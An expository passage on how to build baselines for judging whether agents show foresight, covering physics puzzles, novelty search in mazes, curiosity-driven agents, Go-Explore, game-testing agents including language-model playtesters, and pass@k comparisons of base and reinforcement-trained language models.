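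PHYRE's summary score is a weighted average of the percentage of puzzles solved within each budget from 1 to 100 attempts, with about half of the weight on the first ten. Random placement scores 13% to 14% on the one-ball version. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a survey, gives 86% as the highest published score, from a 2021 method.

General-purpose models have done worse on these puzzles. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, and showed them a summary of their failed attempts. The best, OpenAI's o3, solved 23.1% of puzzles within ten attempts. That is about three times the random agent's rate, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models chose from a grid of positions and a limited number of sizes, which could make a lucky guess either more or less likely. A fair baseline would pick at random from the same positions and sizes.

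### How much of the gap is foresight

The Virtual Tools game can be used to estimate how much looking ahead helps, because its designers built a player that looks ahead and then removed its abilities one at a time. In *The Tools Challenge*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) gave players 20 levels in which they had to get a red object into a green area. The player picks one of three odd-shaped tools, places it somewhere in the scene, and watches what happens. Some levels require launching a ball, while others require propping up a table or knocking over a container.

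The researchers' model tends to propose placing tools above or below objects that can move. It simulates each candidate placement four times with slightly noisy physics, and acts if the red object ends up close enough to the goal on average. If five candidates all look poor, it tries the best of them. It learns from both simulated and real attempts, shifting its later proposals towards placements that nearly worked. This is foresight as defined here, because the model predicts where an object will go and chooses the placement based on that prediction.

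| Player | Levels solved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 4.48 |
| Full model | 77% | 4.24 |
| Model that does not learn from attempts | 69% | 5.38 |
| Model with no preference for placements near objects | 61% | 5.55 |
| Model without simulation | 59% | 5.23 |
| DQN, with learning during each level | 34% | 7.52 |
| Random placement | 32% | 8.88 |

The models and the random player had at most ten attempts per level. The 94 people had a two-minute limit instead, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

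Random placement solves almost a third of the levels, which is high for a game designed to require reasoning about cause and effect. Without simulation, the model solves 59% using only sensible starting points and learning from near misses, apart from a few simulated placements that the researchers allowed it at the start for a fair comparison. Adding full simulation raises the figure to 77%. So 27 of the 45 percentage points between random placement and the full model don't depend on looking ahead before each attempt. Adding the parts in another order would probably change the split, because simulation is more useful when the candidates are good, but treating the whole gap as a measure of foresight would clearly overestimate it.

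DQN barely beat random placement on the 20 test levels, even after training on many variants of five levels. Training alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn enough to beat the random rate.

Which levels a player finds hard is more informative than the player's overall success rate. Across levels, the full model's success rates correlated with people's at 0.86, while the model without simulation matched people much less closely. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, then tested the full model on ten new levels with 50 new participants. Without any adjustment, its success rates correlated with people's at 0.95, and removing simulation again made the match worse. This similarity in which levels were hard is fairly good evidence that people solve these puzzles partly by imagining the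 outcome.

The pattern can also show where foresight is not the difficulty. In one level, the goal is to tip a ball out of a container. The model quickly succeeds by placing a tool underneath, while people prefer to drop something from above and take longer. They can presumably imagine both methods, but they don't consider the easier one first.

### When random actions and random networks disagree

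No single random baseline covers everything that a search without foresight might find. In Mountain Car, at least one random linear network in a thousand reaches the flag, but random *actions* practically never do. The climb from the valley floor to the flag takes about 0.0017 units of energy per unit of mass, on the environment's own scale. A random push adds on average half the variance of the engine's effect on velocity:

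½ × ⅔ × 0.001² ≈ 0.00000033

Over 200 steps this comes to about 0.000067, or a twenty-fifth of what the car needs. A lucky series of pushes could add much more than the average, but the chance of reaching the flag in an episode is probably below one in a million. Trying random linear networks instead would find the detour within a few hundred or a thousand draws, so someone who had tried only random actions would wrongly conclude that undirected search misses it.

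Random actions can also succeed where random networks fail. For example, an agent may have to press two buttons in the right order, with nothing visible changing after the first press. Random actions get the order right a quarter of the time. A network without memory that always takes the action with the highest output keeps pressing the same button because its input stays the same, so no choice of weights can solve the task.

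The gap between random actions and random networks widens as the required sequence gets longer. If an agent has four actions and must walk 20 steps to the right without a mistake, random actions succeed about once in a trillion attempts, since 4^20 is about 1.1 trillion. Roughly a quarter of random networks might succeed, because "always go right" is one of the simplest things a network can do. The one-in-a-trillion rate reflects only the number of steps here, so it is not evidence that a successful agent planned its route.

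If the 20 correct actions follow no pattern, random networks also fail. Most trained agents would fail too, unless they got feedback on their progress along the way. When a trained agent completes a long, irregular sequence that no random baseline finds, the first thing to check is whether the game gave points for completing parts of it, as with EQU in Avida.

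## What novelty-seeking and curiosity find without a goal

An animal can learn the parts of a long sequence through play as well as through rewards for partial success. Psychologists have long argued about how much of an animal's apparent cleverness play explains.

The best-known case is a chimpanzee called Sultan, whom Wolfgang Köhler studied on Tenerife during the First World War. Sultan had two hollow canes, each too short to reach fruit outside his cage. He tried for more than an hour and gave up. Later, while handling the canes idly, he happened to hold them end to end. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, ran to the bars and pulled in the fruit. Köhler saw such solutions as insight, a sudden grasp of how the parts of a problem fit together.

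Paul Schiller gave chimpanzees at the Yerkes Laboratories in Florida sticks that could be fitted together, but no food to reach with them. In *Innate Constituents of Complex Responses in Primates* (1952), he reported that they joined the sticks anyway, in play. Köhler had classed almost all of his chimpanzees' everyday handling of objects as play.

If chimpanzees join sticks for no reason, Sultan may have joined his two canes simply because he had them for an hour. Suppose a playing chimpanzee joins two sticks once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance that it does so at least once in any given hour is then about 63%.

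But this explains only half of what Sultan did, since he also took the long cane straight to the bars. One reply to Köhler is that Sultan was already in the habit of raking in fruit with long sticks. A 1945 experiment by Herbert Birch makes it harder to attribute everything to habit. Most of his six young chimpanzees at first failed to rake in food with a stick. After three days of playing with sticks, with no food to rake in, all six solved the problem within seconds. Play had evidently taught them something they needed, but no reward had taught them to use it to get food. A play baseline therefore shows how easily an animal comes across an action, but not how it chooses when to use it.

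### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Among the evolutionary methods, novelty search is the closest counterpart to play. It measures the novelty of a behaviour x as its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour. Any behaviour whose ρ exceeds a set threshold goes into the archive.

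Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in two mazes. A small neural network steers the robot. Six of its sensors measure the distance to the nearest walls, and four more act as a compass pointing to the goal. The robot solves the maze if it is within five units of the goal when time runs out.

The search describes each robot's behaviour by its final position alone, and dist is the squared distance between two final positions. If a robot's three nearest neighbours finished 2, 3 and 4 units away, its novelty with k = 3 is (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. A robot that ends up in a corner where dozens of others have already stopped scores close to zero.

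For comparison, the researchers ran the same evolutionary algorithm with two other ways of choosing parents. One preferred robots that finished close to the goal, and the other chose at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| How the algorithm chose parents | Medium maze, runs that solved it | Hard maze, runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| By novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| By closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
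| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 rather than 3 for goal-seeking on the hard maze, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

The bottom row, where parents are chosen at random, is a control that Echo's neutral shadow could not provide, because here every robot still attempts the task. On the medium maze, this variation without selection succeeds in about half the runs, and either kind of selection succeeds in all of them. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal does no better than choosing parents at random. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so the robots that score well are the ones stuck behind a wall near it, while the correct route first takes a robot further away.

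The gap in search budget is larger than it appears in the table. With random parents, the 36 failed runs alone used 9 million robots, which is more than 2 million for each of the four successes. Novelty search needed about 42,000 robots per success, counting those used in the run that failed.

Successful robots usually drove directly through the maze. Novelty search produces such a robot in nearly every run without ever selecting for reaching the goal, and on the hard maze the networks averaged only about 33 connections. Turning away from the goal is therefore poor evidence by itself that the robot knows where the longer route leads, although it would look that way to someone who saw only the finished robot. The same was true of the detour in Mountain Car.

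Results were less extreme with a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network's only input was whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the researchers selected for distance. The best robot travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance.

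Selecting for distance has the same weakness here as in Sims's towers, because at first the easiest way to score is to fall a long way forward. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewards each way of falling only until it becomes familiar, and 80% of its runs produced a rhythmic gait. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because novelty search used the robots' positions at every second, while the distance score used only their start and end positions.

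### What counts as different

Novelty search's success on the hard maze depended largely on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking search in 2 of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Without those walls, a robot could drive out into empty space, where every slightly different heading ended somewhere new. Novelty is a useful guide only when the walls are in place, because a robot then has to get past the obstacles to end somewhere new.

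The researchers also changed how the search described behaviour, keeping all the walls in place. When they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, each description became a list of 400 numbers, but the search did not slow significantly. Rounding the final position to a grid slowed the search significantly only when the grid was very coarse. With only 16 squares, the search still succeeded, but it needed about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times as many as before.

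The search did much worse with one short description, which recorded only the robot's distance from the goal. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end at a certain distance, another robot that reaches the same distance along the correct corridor no longer counts as new, so the search discards the robot most useful for reaching the goal.

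Whoever chooses how a novelty search describes behaviour gives the search information about the task. Final position works well in a maze because places matter there. Similarly, describing hide-and-seek by the boxes' positions gave the curious agents the information that boxes matter. If a novelty search misses a behaviour, the reason may be that its description did not distinguish that behaviour from a common one. Reports of a base rate from novelty search should therefore include both the description and the search budget.

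### Whether novelty search samples behaviours evenly

In 2019, Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argued that novelty search in the long run behaves like uniform random sampling of *behaviours* rather than of network weights. A behaviour that only one in a million random networks produces would then turn up as often as one that half of them produce.

The maze results show how far a real search can be from this limit. The hard maze measures 200 by 200 units, and a circle of radius five around the goal covers about 0.2% of that area. A search that drew final positions uniformly would hit the goal about once in 500 tries. Novelty search took about 35,000 tries, presumably because it used most of them to evolve networks that could reach the far parts of the maze. Uniform sampling at best describes the search after those networks have evolved.

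In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune tested whether novelty search does more than try things until one works. If it does not, its robots should have learned nothing that helps them elsewhere. The researchers moved 50 robots that had solved the hard maze into a new one more than twice as wide, laid out so that a robot following a memorised route would hit a wall almost immediately.

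Without any further evolution, the transferred robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks. Random networks with the same number of neurons also did worse, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage. When evolution then continued with goals at 14 different points, novelty search reached 10 of the 14 significantly faster starting from the transferred robots than from random networks.

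Robots that had evolved by goal-seeking explored the new maze about as well. Collecting 50 of them took 306 runs, a success rate of about 16%. That is higher than 3 in 40, perhaps because each run could test up to 500,000 robots instead of 250,000.

The transferred robots had probably acquired general habits such as steering away from walls. They coped with an unfamiliar maze even though the search that produced them represents no future consequences, and nothing suggests that the robots looked ahead. This matters for judging trained agents, because people often treat success in an unfamiliar place as a sign of understanding.

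### Rewarding surprise at every step

Novelty search scores a whole policy once, at the end of an episode. A curiosity bonus arrives after every action, so a learning agent can find out which of its actions led somewhere new. In the prediction-error version, the bonus is, up to a constant factor,

r = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, φ the compressed description and f the forward model.

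A well-known weakness of this bonus is that some things never become predictable. Suppose an action flips a coin and the description records heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. An agent could earn more by flipping the coin repeatedly than by exploring a building it already partly knows. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a television in a virtual maze. When the agent could switch it to a random channel, the agent took much longer to get through the maze.

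*Random network distillation*, which some of the hide-and-seek agents used, avoids predicting the future altogether. As Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, describe it, the method uses two networks. The first, φ̂, has random weights that never change. The second, φ, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error on the new state:

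r = (φ̂(s′) − φ(s′))²

The second network gets better at states it has seen often, so its error is a rough measure of unfamiliarity. In the coin example, there are only two outcomes, so after enough flips the second network reproduces the first one's output for both. The bonus then disappears, even though nobody can predict the next flip. A screen that showed a completely new picture every time could still distract the agent.

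Neither network predicts what an action will do, so an agent trained on this bonus has even less that could be mistaken for foresight than one with a forward model. It might still develop a plan inside its policy, as the Sokoban agents did, but the bonus doesn't require one.

### Breakout, Mario and Pong without the score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone and removed the signal that an episode had ended, so dying was like any other event in the game. The agents still scored higher than a random agent in at least 70% of the Atari games.

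In Breakout, the curious agents learned to hit the ball and knock out bricks. Each missing brick makes the pattern of the wall less familiar, while losing all the lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agents therefore stay alive and score points as a side effect of seeking unfamiliar patterns.

In Super Mario Bros., moving right leads to both new scenery and the end of the level. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, curious agents reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses, so an observer would naturally say they were trying to finish the game.

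Two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play, which they would not have done if each had been trained to win. Their rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the original games console, and the colours on the screen changed. Nobody was looking for this glitch, and the agents did not exploit it. Their policies stopped working when the colours changed.

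Burda and colleagues point out that the curiosity bonus often matches the score a game's designers wrote. Designers tend to put new things where they want players to go, so a curious agent's high score depends a lot on how the game is laid out. A trained agent's success in the same game could also depend on that layout.

### Random actions from saved positions

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows how much random actions can find if the search never loses its place. It shrinks each screen image to a tiny greyscale picture and treats situations with the same picture as one. Its exploration stage needs no neural network:

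1. Pick a saved situation, with a preference for those it has visited less often.
2. Restore the game to exactly that point.
3. Take random actions for a short time.
4. Save any situation whose picture is new, or replace an old entry if the new route to it is better.

Returning to saved positions makes long sequences of correct moves much easier to find. With four actions available at each step, random play makes 20 correct moves in a row only about once in a trillion attempts. If the search instead saves its position after every correct move and picks evenly among its saved positions, it needs far fewer tries. With n positions saved, it picks the furthest one with probability 1/n and then makes the right move with probability 1/4, so the next step takes 4n tries on average. Adding this up for n = 1 to 20 gives 4 × 210, or 840 tries.

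The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb, jump and collect keys for a long time between rewards. Random play almost never scores. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best result for a learning program. When the researchers also gave it information about which features of the game mattered, such as the player's room, it averaged more than 650,000. Both averages are for policies trained in a second stage to imitate the best routes. This stage was needed because a fixed list of moves fails as soon as conditions vary.

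Go-Explore is partly goal-directed, since it uses the score to choose between routes to the same place. But it doesn't represent future consequences, so finding long, precise sequences like these doesn't require foresight. Its budget is hard to compare with an ordinary trained agent's, because the ordinary agent has to play its way back to a distant room after every mistake.

### Curiosity in Crafter

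Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that Danijar Hafner published in 2021, has 22 achievements. Some, such as collecting wood, take a few moves. To mine a diamond, the agent first has to make a table and a series of better and better pickaxes, and find the materials for each. An agent has a million steps in which to learn.

Hafner combines the achievements into one score:

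S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to unlocking something rare than to repeating something common. It also means that the score isn't a success rate. An agent that unlocked ten achievements in half of its episodes, and never unlocked the other twelve, would score only about 5%.

Random actions score 1.6%, and agents trained on random network distillation alone score 2.0%. PPO, which gets a reward for each new achievement, scores 4.6%, and human experts reach about 50%. Random and curious agents both unlock some simple achievements, but neither collects a diamond.

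Curiosity helped much less in Crafter than in Mario. One likely reason is that Crafter generates a new landscape for every episode, so an agent can keep finding unfamiliar scenery by walking around, without building anything. That would be the same problem as in the maze with two walls missing. In Mario, an agent soon runs out of new scenery unless it gets past the obstacles.

Individual achievements make better baselines than the combined score. If a trained agent collects wood, comparing it with random play is enough. If it makes an iron pickaxe, both undirected baselines will probably fail to make one, but the reward for each earlier tool may be enough to explain how the agent learned the sequence.

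### Curious agents as game testers

Game studios have a practical interest in how often undirected search finds glitches, because they want to find them before players do. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents at the games company Electronic Arts to explore a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and sequences of jumps. The system saves a new point whenever an agent gets more than five metres from every point it has already saved. The reward for reaching a point is

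R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits so far. The hundredth visit still earns 0.4, so an agent has time to learn the way to a new place before the reward for it runs out.

The agents covered about 90% of the map in around 24 hours, while a random policy reached only the easily accessible areas. Both started their episodes from previously visited points, so the starting points can't explain the difference. Saved positions were enough for Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, but on this map random actions could not manage the hard climbs between them.

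The researchers had planted some of the problems that the curious agents exposed, such as a stretch of wall that agents could walk through. Others surprised the researchers. At one corner, the slope of the walls let agents climb to a platform without taking the lift. Elsewhere, agents got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. This is very close to the imagined wall-climber with its crate, though these agents were rewarded only for visiting new places.

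### Touching, repeating and reporting a glitch

An agent *touches* a glitch if its behaviour triggers the error at least once. It *repeats* the glitch if its policy triggers the error reliably. It *reports* the glitch if it identifies what happened as an error. A claim that "the agent found a bug" could refer to any of these, and they have very different base rates.

The agents thrown into the sky had triggered a glitch, but a person, rather than the agents, identified it by looking at their recorded paths. The researchers had drawn a boundary around the map, and the software recorded the path of any agent that crossed it at a new place.

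Sestini and colleagues counted found and reported bugs separately in a similar map. Their method, CCPT, trains agents on a mixture of curiosity and imitation. People first record the intended route to a goal area, and the agent's reward is

R = α × r_c + (1 − α) × r_i + r_e

Here r_c is the bonus from random network distillation, r_i rewards moving like the people in the recordings, and r_e rewards reaching the goal area. The system draws α at random between 0 and 1 for each episode and passes the value to the agent, so a single network learns both to explore and to imitate.

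After training, the system takes the episodes with α of at least 0.5 that reached the goal and highlights those whose average curiosity bonus exceeds a threshold, since they must have taken an unusual route.

| Training | States visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed mixture of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
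| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

Agents driven by curiosity alone explored the most ground and encountered ten of the planted bugs, but the system highlighted only three. Without recordings of the intended route, the system has little basis for telling a broken route from a normal one. By the end of training, curious agents may have used both routes so often that they get little bonus for either.

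CCPT detects unusual routes, whether or not they are errors, so it would presumably also highlight a legitimate shortcut. The "curiosity only" agents may also have had a goal of sorts, because setting α to 1 in the formula keeps the reward for reaching the goal area.

One CCPT agent found a glitch that let it jump repeatedly in mid-air, and used it to get over a wall. The researchers note that it had learned to use the glitch and was not just triggering it by chance. The reward adequately explains this repeated use. Once a few lucky jumps had carried the agent over the wall, reaching the goal area was worth 10 points per time step, so training would strengthen whatever behaviour had led there. Tests like those for the wall-climber would be needed to find out whether the agent jumps *because* it foresees the other side of the wall.

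### Testers with a separate judge

Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, built three small grid games with 12 levels and 45 bugs. Their agents produce sequences of moves, and a separate program replays each sequence, compares what happens with the game's design, and reports the bugs. The agents competed well with human testers at finding bugs.

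The researchers gave these agents test goals, such as checking whether a player can walk through a wall, so they are not an undirected baseline. Some also used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible future moves before choosing one. But like curious agents, they keep track of what they have already tried. Bumping into a solid wall changes nothing in the game, so an agent rewarded for testing walls could otherwise collect the reward forever at the same spot. Ariyurek and colleagues therefore gave the agents a record that marks each wall as tested.

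A survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, treats encountering a defect and recognising it as separate capabilities, and notes that a skilled player can miss a defect. A checker may also recognise an error immediately but be unable to reach the place where it occurs.

Language models can both play a game and report bugs in it. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes a tester built at Riot Games from existing language models. The tester plays an unpublished role-playing game through commands such as "talk to this character", and it can file a report stating what it expected, what it observed, and whether the problem stops it from continuing. The researchers prepared 48 sets of quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug, and each model played all 96 versions once.

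| Model | Planted bugs reported (of 48) | Other real bugs reported | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 10.7% |

These counts include only the bugs each model reported, and a model may have triggered others without noticing, so they can't be compared directly with the ten bugs touched through curiosity alone. The differences between models are also uncertain. A result of 31 out of 48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 78%, which includes Sol's 54%. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest, while Luna and Sol had 30. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the reports, including its own, but it could check them against the list of planted bugs and the game's code.

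A random baseline for this test would pick from the same commands at random for the same length of time. It might run into a good number of the bugs, especially misplaced objects near the starting point, but it would report none of them. A fairer comparison for reports would show a model recordings of random play and ask it to point out anything wrong. If the model found nearly as many bugs that way, most of the skill would be in recognising errors rather than choosing where to go.

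Maniar and Banatt's tester fills in the expected result when it files the report, after it has seen what happened. The entry therefore doesn't show that the tester predicted anything before acting. A better test of foresight would be to ask the model to write down its prediction before each action and check whether its choice changes when the prediction does.

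## Repeated sampling as a baseline for language-model agents

For a language model that plays or tests games, the same model at an earlier stage of its training is a better baseline than random typing, which would be useless because random characters almost never spell a command.

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pretraining* produces a *base model* by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers often train the base model further with reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), for example, the model might solve maths problems while a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the trained model does something clever, researchers can give the base model the same task many times and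 count how often it does the same thing.

That count matters because of how the training works. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward. Training then makes the tokens of positively weighted answers more likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries produces a right answer in only 0.8% of such groups. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new ways of reasoning are therefore the ones that provide no signal. The paper argues that a well-chosen order of problems can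 get around this.

### Counting successes with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. It depends on the model's true success rate on the problem, which researchers don't know, so they generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator:

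pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of selections of k answers that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model writes four answers and one is right. Three of the six possible pairs include the right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the formula for repeated tries would instead give 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. This shortcut gives too low a figure on average. For example, if the true success rate is 50%, pass@2 is 75%. Two samples contain zero, one or two right answers with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The shortcut gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%, while the unbiased estimator, which counts pairs as above, gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

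The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. This is ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and, at large k, roughly the share of problems that the model can solve within k samples.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

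Yue's team also followed one 7-billion-weight model through training on competition maths.

| Stage of training | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

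As training progressed, accuracy on single attempts rose, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't create new ways of reasoning. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did increase the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

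The results are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. On the MATH500 benchmark, models trained with each of the six algorithms compared still scored slightly higher than the base model even at k = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The gaps are one to six problems, so they may be chance, but they don't show the base model overtaking the trained ones.

### Lucky guesses and truncated answers

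*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which describes several of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested, reports that training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 percentage points. It presents this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank existing answers. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding if the gain is at smaller values of k.

Another objection is that a base model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, is also correct. A second language model checks each chain several times. The paper reports that a 32-billion-parameter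 base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated that correct answers could be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but base models also caught up on programming tasks, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. Luck probably explains some, but not most, of the base models' success in maths.

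The most thorough reply, Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), questions whether the curves cross at all. Yang re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue's team had used, and required statistical support for both an early lead and a later loss. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

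A tight length limit can make a base model look less capable than it is, because an answer that gets cut off counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. The two curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, where far fewer answers were cut off, and the difference was statistically supported.

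Yang then tested four models at the longer limit on 1,060 new problems. The two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base at between about 10 and 60 attempts. The evidence did not show that the two with 7 billion weights fell behind. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had argued that earlier training runs were too short to produce new abilities. ProRL's longer training did not prevent the crossover, though one small model is weak evidence.

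Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL, the trained model, solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Such a split can make the curves cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one to 50% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 1% to 25%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. In Yang's data, the whole loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Other problems that the base model rarely solved became several times easier.

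### Tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again might extend its abilities further than training on single answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adapts pass@k to agents that work this way. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of interaction each. The paper counts training as expanding an agent's capability if the trained agent can solve a problem that the base agent cannot solve in any number of attempts.

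No experiment can directly show that a behaviour is new in the sense that the base agent could never produce it. If every token has some chance of being chosen, the base agent will produce any given sequence of commands eventually. Sampling software often excludes the least likely tokens, which makes some sequences impossible, but which ones are impossible then depends on a software setting. In practice, "new" has to mean that the base agent doesn't produce the behaviour within a stated number of attempts. A base agent that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%.

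*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same measure and finds that training can extend what an agent achieves, though the advantage may shrink or reverse when the agent has fewer rounds. The gains came mainly from better execution of long tasks and better recovery from errors, while individual actions did not consistently improve. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time succeeds in about 36% of attempts if it can't repair its errors, and in about 60% if it can repair half of them.

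An agent can repair errors by reacting to error messages, without having predicted anything, so its success alone doesn't show better planning. The kind of improvement therefore matters as well as the size of the gap between the agent and the repeated-sampling baseline.

### The "aha moment" before training

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company reported an "aha moment" during training, in which the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait". Many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect.

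In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, as a baseline for self-reflection. They gave it 500 maths questions, searched its answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had another language model judge each answer. They combined the two methods because each makes mistakes. For example, a keyword search also catches "increase k and check again", which is just a step in a calculation.

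The base model already reflected on its answers fairly often. One answer broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour, although R1-Zero showed it more often. Liu and colleagues counted a question if at least one of eight answers contained self-reflection. If 10% of answers contained it, they would count 57% of questions, so their figures are better evidence that base models self-reflect than of how often they do.

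They also checked whether self-reflection helped R1-Zero by sampling 100 answers per question and comparing those with and without it. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. But a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly, so this doesn't show that reflecting is useless.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, which people often interpret as deeper thought. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the growth comes from GRPO, which divides each answer's weight by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a fifth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

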